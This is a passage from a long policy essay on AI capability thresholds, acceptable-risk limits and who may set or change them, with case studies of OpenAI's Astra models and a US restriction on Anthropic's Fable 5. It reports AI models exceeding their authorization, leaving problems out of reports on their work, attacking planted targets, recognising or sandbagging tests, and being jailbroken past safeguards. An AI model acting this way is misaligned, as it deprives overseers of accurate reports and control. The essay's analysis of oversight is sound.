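This rise does not contradict the finding that the pace of progress had not doubled. Suppose the 26 percent is a share of working time, the steps of a project follow one another, and Claude does its share instantly. The remaining 74 percent takes as long as before, so the project's speed increases by a factor of:

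1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the speed. The true effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it. It could also be larger, if cheap AI labour lets a company run experiments it would otherwise skip. Claude's share of the work is easier to measure than the pace of progress, but it can't show whether the threshold has been crossed. It is more useful as an early warning, because a share that grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months could soon be much larger.

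In September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had not reached its High level for self-improvement. The model fixed 78 percent of a set of real faults in OpenAI's own research experiments, which was below the threshold for High. Experienced researchers had taken hours or days to solve these faults. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first model it had released with that rating. Infobae reports that before expanding the model's use inside the company, OpenAI built a central system that monitors the tasks its models carry out and can stop them.

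### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of capability thresholds

OpenAI also held back a model because of how it behaved. In late September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been preparing for release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. In that explanation, OpenAI did not name any capability level that the model had crossed. Yet it treated the model more severely than GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed the highest level in OpenAI's framework and went on sale two days after the company said so.

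Good behaviour is at least as hard to prove as the absence of a capability. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that misbehaves in one task out of 100 would still have a good chance of getting through 100 tests without a single failure:

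0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Such a model would therefore look perfect more than a third of the time, and people would then use it for millions of tasks. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence. OpenAI later added a note to its report on Astra saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

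GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour. But it was more likely to leave out problems it had run into when reporting on its work. OpenAI had given a similar fault as one reason for holding back GPT-6.1. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra, but disclosed the problem and said it was investigating the cause.

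## How much risk is too much?

Every capability threshold rests on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and AI companies rarely say what theirs is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in older high-risk industries and found that none stated an acceptable risk as both a probability and a severity. Some gave only the severity. OpenAI called harm severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't make clear what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

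The comparison comes from SaferAI, whose staff helped write the standard it uses to score companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, but their 2026 definitions still rely on words such as "catastrophic" and "severe" without specifying a probability.

### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive their capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. Ideally, a regulator would set that level. Analysts would then trace the ways a model could cause harm and find the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable level.

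Suppose a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a deadly biological attack. If analysts expect five groups a year to attempt one with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 0.02 points. If they expect 50 groups, the allowed increase falls to 0.002 points. No laboratory trial could measure changes that small, and nobody knows how many groups there will be. Koessler and colleagues therefore think the estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company could keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too high if it had good reason to distrust them or if the capability had substantial benefits.

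Even rough estimates put different dangers in the same units, so a company can see whether it is spending heavily to prevent one kind of death while neglecting another. A limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. Estimates also account for how likely a catastrophe is. Companies that ask only whether a capability could cause one tend to overlook this, and may set their thresholds too strictly as a result.

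A risk limit can also work directly, as a second check in case the capability thresholds are wrong or out of date. Koessler and colleagues suggest that, while risk estimates remain poor, exceeding the limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the model.

### What aviation and nuclear power do

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours can be checked against experience because aircraft fly so much. At that limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average, and investigators would notice if failures came more often.

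Britain's nuclear regulator, like some others, sets two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that it considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Regulators have usually set risk limits by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, or by copying other industries. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some of this spread reflects differences between the activities, but limits can differ by a factor of 100,000 even for familiar hazards such as dangerous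 cargo and tunnels.

#### Why these limits transfer poorly to AI

AI developers have no standard unit for measuring risk like aviation's flight-hour. Under a limit of 0.1 percent per model, ten models released in a year could together carry about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The American space industry faced a smaller version of this problem when it had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. AI regulators would have to decide which risks to add together before they could choose a limit.

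Anyone setting a risk threshold for AI would also have to decide how large an area to count victims in. American nuclear regulators consider people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society, but someone could use an AI model to attack a hospital on another continent.

The worst harms feared from AI are also far larger than those that industrial safety limits were designed for. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people. If only the expected number of deaths mattered, it would allow a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident that kills 1,000. The actual limit is 1 in a billion, because the rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. If the rule were extended to 10 million deaths, far beyond its purpose, the limit would be 1 in 100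 quadrillion, which no AI developer could show that its model met.

Older industries also learned from their accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI disasters might leave no chance to learn. Testing an AI model also differs from inspecting a reactor valve, because the model might deliberately do badly on the test.

One way to avoid setting absolute numbers for acceptable risk is to compare a new system with existing technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a European transport principle that a new system must be no riskier than the best existing ones. This works when the existing systems are acceptably safe, but for AI the baseline moves, so small increases in risk can add up unnoticed.

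### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how people can agree on the evidence and still choose very different triggers. None of its figures is an estimate of the real risk. Suppose a government should delay a model when the expected harm from releasing it exceeds the cost of delay:

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of delay

The break-even probability is therefore the cost of delay divided by the size of the harm. Imagine a safety official who thinks a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a delay, which would prevent it, would cost $50 billion:

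$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5%

A trade official accepts both figures but thinks the delay would also give up a national lead worth $1 trillion:

$1.05 trillion ÷ $10 trillion = 10.5%

The trade official's trigger is 21 times higher. If risk is proportional to training compute, a model needs 21 times as much compute to reach it. For example, if a model trained with 10^26 operations carried a risk of 0.5 percent, one trained with 2.1 × 10^27 would carry a risk of 10.5 percent. At the four- to five-fold yearly growth in compute that Erben and colleagues estimated, developers would go from one trigger to the other in about two years. The two officials would appear to belong to opposed camps, although they differ on only one input to the calculation.

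| Change to the assumptions | Safety official's trigger | Trade official's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Delay costs $500 billion, before counting the lead | 5% | 15% |
| Harm costs $1,000 trillion | 0.005% | 0.105% |
| Delay prevents only a tenth of the harm | 5% | Never |

### What the camps put into the calculation

The halt camp tends to assume a high probability and an enormous harm. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity would be close to or above even the trade official's first trigger, and $10 trillion is far too low an estimate of the harm from extinction. David Sacks's argument about liability supports a lower probability, because if fear of lawsuits makes companies careful, harm is less likely even before the government acts.

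Harm counts for more when it is irreversible. A company can release a delayed model next year, but nobody can undo a pandemic. If the safety official counted permanent harm as ten times worse, in the spirit of the Dutch rule, the trigger would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 percent. The trade official could reply that a lost lead might be permanent too.

The benefits lost to delay are also uncertain. When maritime regulators decided how much risk an industry could justify, they used company revenue to estimate its benefits, but Koessler and colleagues note that revenue may miss much of the value of scientific advances. Delaying a new medicine by a month is worse than delaying a useful office assistant by a month, and a developer may not know which of these its model will produce.

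Rivals' behaviour determines whether a delay gives up a lead and how much harm it prevents. If a foreign company would release an equally dangerous model soon afterwards, a delay at home might prevent only a tenth of the harm. The trade official's break-even probability then rises to 105 percent, so no test result could justify a delay. A freeze that both countries could verify, like the one Susan Rice wants, would largely remove both effects and bring the official's break-even probability back towards 0.5 percent, even if nobody changed their view of how dangerous the model is.

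### How far can better evidence bring the triggers together?

Better evaluations mainly improve the estimate of probability. If the two officials agreed that a model carried a 0.1 percent risk, neither would delay it. Both would delay it at 20 percent, but at 3 percent they would disagree, however good the test. An evaluation of the model doesn't measure the value of a technological lead or predict what a foreign government will do.

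Still, shared evidence can remove much of the disagreement when people express their triggers in compute or capability. Suppose the trade official at first thinks a model trained with 10^26 operations carries a risk of only 0.05 percent, a tenth of the safety official's estimate. The trade official would then wait until 2.1 × 10^28 operations to restrict models, 210 times the safety official's trigger. If tests persuaded both officials that the safety official's estimate was right, the gap would shrink to a factor of 21.

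The gap between the triggers would shrink further if danger rose steeply with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the risk by 100, the triggers would differ by only a factor of 4.6, or about a year of compute growth. People who disagree about the acceptable risk might then want to restrict almost the same generation of models. But if danger rises slowly, a small difference in acceptable risk can separate their triggers by several generations.

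Evidence can improve some of the other inputs too. Intelligence agencies can study how far behind a rival is, and insurers can study what cyberattacks cost. But every evaluation leaves some uncertainty, so people can choose the estimate that suits them. Some of the disagreement is also about values. Two officials could agree on every fact and still delay different models if one cares mainly about domestic prosperity and the other gives equal weight to people in every country.

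### Europe lets companies choose the acceptable risk

The European Union's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code must define its own levels of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and explain how using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities, those abilities improve after testing, or people get around the safeguards. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must first make the risk acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess it again.

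The acceptance rules don't specify a maximum probability or a number of deaths. Under the code, one company could try to justify using the safety official's 0.5 percent and another the trade official's 10.5 percent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the level of risk they will accept but must do so in advance, so they can't loosen it just before a release decision. They can still revise their frameworks for later models, but they must record what they changed and why, which makes it harder to weaken a standard quietly.

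The EU's Code of Practice requires more than most companies have done on their own. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. Before selling a model, a company that has signed the code must send the EU's AI Office its risk estimates, its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For instance, a company might write that its reasons hold only if users can't remove the model's safeguards. The AI Office would then know which new evidence should reopen the decision, even if it disagreed with the company about how much risk is acceptable.

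### Proposed limits for intolerable risk

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) tried to specify which risks companies and governments should refuse to accept. Their recommendations, from the University of California, Berkeley, cover eight kinds of risk, including several that developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. One threshold for cyberattacks is the ability to help create new or highly sophisticated attacks. A model also crosses a threshold if it can copy itself, substantially speed up AI research, or persistently deceive the people who test it. The social thresholds include bias that exceeds accepted industry standards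 and leads to substantially unequal outcomes, and job losses that push large groups of people into poverty without support such as a basic income.

Raman and colleagues say that crossing some of these thresholds should lead to more risk management rather than a halt in development. They recommend setting thresholds well before the point of severe harm, and they aim for "good, not perfect" ones because waiting for reliable data could mean waiting for a disaster.

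Their safety margins have large practical effects. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, because nobody can take back weights that others have copied. Half of OpenAI's expert-based cutoff for virology questions would be about 15 percent, little more than a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's score. Such a rule would prevent anyone from publishing the weights of a model nearly as capable as Astra, so David Bellamy's institute would have good reason to oppose it.

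They also give evaluators the option of checking whether the top of the plausible range, and not just the best estimate, is below the threshold. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory, the best combined estimate from the trial by Hong and colleagues would be below it, but the top of the plausible range would not. When the range overlaps the threshold like this, Raman and colleagues would run a larger study.

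Raman and colleagues also reject the trade-off in the break-even model. They write that intolerable risks are "absolute" and that no benefit can justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them, though regulators may weigh benefits against the lesser risks that come before. Taken literally, this sets the break-even probability at zero, which every powerful model exceeds. They avoid this problem by defining most of their thresholds by capabilities or effects, without a probability. They accept that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the chance of using it successfully were close to zero, but prefer a cautious threshold until someone can estimate that chance. As Koessler and colleagues warn, leaving out likelihood can lead to restrictions on models that would have done little harm.

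### Should anyone put numbers on unprecedented harms?

Numerical risk estimates can look like measurements even when they are guesses. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company that needs a low estimate to release a model will find a way to produce one. They suggest having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily see how one answer affects the final decision. This helps against deliberate manipulation but not against a bias that the assessors share. If an attack has five stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3.1 percent chance. If every assessor says 40 percent instead, the estimate falls by two-thirds, to about 1 percent.

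Raman and colleagues warn that relying only on probabilities can lead people to neglect dangers for which no meaningful estimate exists. Ziosi and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions and has trouble accounting for harms that nobody can price, such as damage to fundamental rights.

These are good reasons not to let a calculation decide alone, but a company that releases a model has accepted some chance of harm whether or not it gives a number. Writing that chance down lets other people challenge it and notice if the company later accepts a higher one.

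When the estimates are too wide to use, Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures. In the break-even model, a probability range of 0.01 to 10 percent gives an expected harm of $1 billion to $1 trillion, so the calculation doesn't show whether a delay is worth $50 billion. Someone using this method would look for an option with tolerable results across most of that range. One candidate is a limited release through the company's own servers. It preserves some of the benefits, and the company can end it if the danger proves greater than expected.

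## Who sets a threshold, and who may change it?

AI companies write the thresholds in their safety frameworks, can change them, and judge whether their own models have crossed them. Public law usually divides these powers. Legislators write the threshold, an agency may be able to adjust it, and a developer or regulator decides whether a particular model has reached it. A strict threshold does not protect anyone if a company about to cross it can raise it, or if the official who applies it can ignore the evidence.

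| Regime | Who writes the threshold | Who can amend it | Who decides that a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | The company | The company |
| EU AI Act (10^25 operations) | EU legislators | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The developer must notify, and the Commission can designate models itself |
| California's SB 53 (10^26) | The state legislature | The legislature, on a state department's advice | The developer, subject to enforcement by the state |
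| Executive Order 14409 (classified) | The director of the National Security Agency | The same director | The same director |
| FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill (10^26) | Congress | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards | The developer, subject to federal enforcement |

### Companies that change their own rules

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to seek input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside a company has to approve its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

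This promise is strong in that it covers development as well as release, but each signatory defines "intolerable" for itself and can later change its definition.

Under its framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is easy to get elsewhere, withholding it from OpenAI's users prevents little harm.

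Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, read the clause as a sign that competition influences OpenAI's decisions more than safety does. The company's promise to stay above its rival's level partly answers this concern. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could relax, and the company that stands to gain from relaxing would judge whether the conditions were met.

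In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that a lone pause would favour less careful developers. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment at which people would raise the alarm. Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause among several close competitors would achieve little. But outsiders rely on a pledge like this for times when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic was free to withdraw it as such a time approached.

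Some laws now make these changes more visible. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, and the federal bill contains a similar rule. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice must say who internally is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Outsiders can therefore criticise the explanation and find out who was responsible, but they cannot block the change.

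### Europe divides the powers

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a regulation that legislators authorise the Commission to make on a specified point. It can raise or lower the figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can then block the change by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission could therefore change the threshold within months without reopening the whole Act.

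When the Commission considers designating a model below 10^25, it weighs criteria that include the model's size, training data and capabilities. A panel of independent scientific experts can't designate a model itself, but it can prompt a designation with a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the EU. A developer can contest a classification at the time of notification. It can also ask for a reassessment six months or more after a designation, but only with new reasons.

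By late November 2026, almost four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not amended the figure. No prominent case has yet tested its power to designate smaller models or the panel's power to issue alerts. Both powers exist to deal with small models that have dangerous capabilities, so it is hard to know how quickly the Commission would act on one.

### Thresholds that can only go up

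LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a way for Congress to combine legitimacy with speed. Congress would write a basic definition into law, and an agency would add a more technical one that it could update as the technology changes.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, follows this approach only in part. It would set a threshold of 10^26 operations in federal law, along with revenue and spending thresholds for the heavier duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review these figures at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but never lower them. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*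 page.

The bill would let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, which fits poorly with its criteria for changing them. The under secretary would have to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. More efficient training is a reason to lower the thresholds, but only Congress could do that.

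But people who build open-weight models have a reason to want this limit. They fear that a regulator will start with a threshold that only the richest companies reach and later lower it to cover everyone else. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25, for example, would bring in models the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or monitor the people who run them. If the law required either, a lower threshold would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model above it.

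California's vetoed SB 1047 protected small developers differently, through a $100 million cost test. From 2027, a state agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but lowering it would not have extended the bill to new models that cost less than $100 million to train.

SB 53, which California passed instead, leaves the decision with the legislature. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. This keeps elected politicians responsible for the threshold and gives them regular technical advice, though they can ignore it.

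### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs security agencies to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.

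Crossing this threshold has light consequences. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with officials to choose those partners. The order says the relevant section does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release.

Even a voluntary scheme met resistance. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, recounts how Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May after David Sacks passed on Silicon Valley's objections. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access and had no penalties. Trump said it would get in the way of America's lead over China. He objected to what the order might do to American companies, not to how capable a model had to be before the order covered it.

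The administration finished its AI framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but that the tests and the threshold remain classified.

Secrecy has some justification. If developers knew the exact test, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on AI and chip controls, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that publishing the standards would probably help, but that a classified system could work because so few companies build such models. But lawyers quoted in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) point out that developers may have little idea where the threshold lies, which raises concerns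 about subjectivity and accountability. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a written description of the threshold and keeping only the test questions secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as third parties, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from AI developers, but they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

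### How the government restricted Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without using the order's threshold. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

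Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. McGuire describes it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice the government uses to tell a single company which of its exports need a licence.

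The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The executive order's ban on compulsory licensing didn't prevent this, because it applies only to powers that the relevant section of the order might create, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that nobody had used export controls to restrict an AI model before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled exports of model weights, but it set a compute threshold in a public rule, so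 a company could have worked out in advance whether it applied.

#### What had the model done?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said it understood the problem to be a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one. By its account, the technique mainly involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

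After reviewing the Amazon report, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, a capability threshold low enough to cover what Fable 5 did in the report would also have covered models already on sale.

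These claims come from a company that wanted its product back, and the government has not published its own analysis. Officials gave a different account, calling the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". They could also argue that a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is unusually dangerous. But CNAS notes that in April the UK's AI Security Institute took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Commerce Department didn't put similar controls on that model. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated the two companies consistently.

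#### How the restriction ended

The conditions for lifting the controls were also unclear. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. Yet on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to "certain trusted partners", because the company had made progress in addressing the risks. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do.

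The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lawyers from Cravath, Swaine & Moore told Slaughter and May that restrictions on Mythos 5 remained for organisations outside the United States.

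The case also affected other companies. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. McGuire thinks the episode showed that the supposedly voluntary system is in effect mandatory. Companies have good reason to treat such requests as orders after seeing a competitor lose its best model for more than two weeks.

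#### Misuse of power, or a necessary response?

Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful military use. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way.

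The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed the shutdown on Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, arguing that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it. His argument has some merit, because Anthropic had judged the underlying model too dangerous for general release, which gave the government reason to care whether the safeguards worked. But that doesn't explain why this gap in the safeguards justified a shutdown when others hadn't.

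Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent process set by law. The company objected to how the Commerce Department had used such a power. CNAS similarly wants a standing process in which the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and assess how serious it is.

Anthropic and CNAS have both proposed scales for scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. CNAS uses four similar factors, which also distinguish a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that works throughout a long task. With a common scale, officials could have compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 before acting. Neither scale includes a score at which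 the government should shut a model down, so somebody would still have to set that threshold.

### Who can be trusted with the decision?

The best argument for letting companies set thresholds is that they know their models. They can run tests before release, see what users try to do, and fix a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. But a company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay its own revenue, and it may be making that judgement just as a rival is about to overtake it.

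A government can claim to act for the people who would bear the harm, and it can bind every company at once. Depending on the procedure, though, it may act too slowly or without prior review. Europe's figure has stayed the same for almost three years while the technology has advanced, partly because changing it takes a formal act that others can veto. The Commerce Department needed only a letter, so it could act within days, but nobody had to approve its reasons first. Procedures that prevent abuse tend to take longer, and delay is dangerous if a model really is helping people hack into hospitals.

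One compromise is to allow fast action that expires unless the government justifies it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a first order would lapse after 45 days, the developer could challenge it in court, and each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. By contrast, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, as the company described it, gave no detailed reasons.

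Fear of political misuse also affects how people see voluntary rules. Before the Fable 5 letter, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned about Executive Order 14409. He said that letting the government help choose a model's first users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A supporter of strict safety rules could share his worry, because officials could also decline to use such a power against a company they favour.

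### Licensed verifiers as judges

The FRONTIER Act would give part of the judging to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the under secretary licenses to assess whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough. A developer would have to retain one if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that somewhat smaller developers would need only an outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

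Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods. The under secretary would license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. If a verifier later decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but it would have no power to block the model.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than a testing method fixed in law. It also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent.

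Competition could also make verifiers lenient, because a developer that can choose among several has a reason to pick the one most likely to approve its models. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected. It can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. These rules give verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses, perhaps even trivial ones.

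Rare disasters are a poor way to find out which verifiers are careless, though. If a verifier approved models that together carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, its chance of getting through ten years without one would be:

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

The government would therefore have to check the verifiers' work before anything went wrong, which takes skilled staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the bill does enough to establish the office responsible for these checks.

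Verifiers would also need to decide how much risk is acceptable. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the break-even calculation in which two officials chose very different triggers because only one counted the loss of a national lead. Two honest verifiers could disagree in the same way after running identical tests. The under secretary could set minimum standards for assessments that require verifiers to use common assumptions, but the bill doesn't specify any.

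## Where do rival plans put the line that stops or slows development?

Plans to stop AI development usually set an exact limit, while plans to slow it mostly leave the number for later. The halt camp's limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference, compared with a tenfold difference between the European and US thresholds. The conditional camp wants slower progress but hasn't settled what to measure, and the light-touch camp wants no limit on development.

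### A treaty with a cap of 10^24

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's plan would also limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements.

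These caps are far below today's largest training runs. GPT-4 probably used about 20 times the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues estimate that even two fairly economical open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four and five times the limit. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and guessing too high could be disastrous. They also expect better methods to make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

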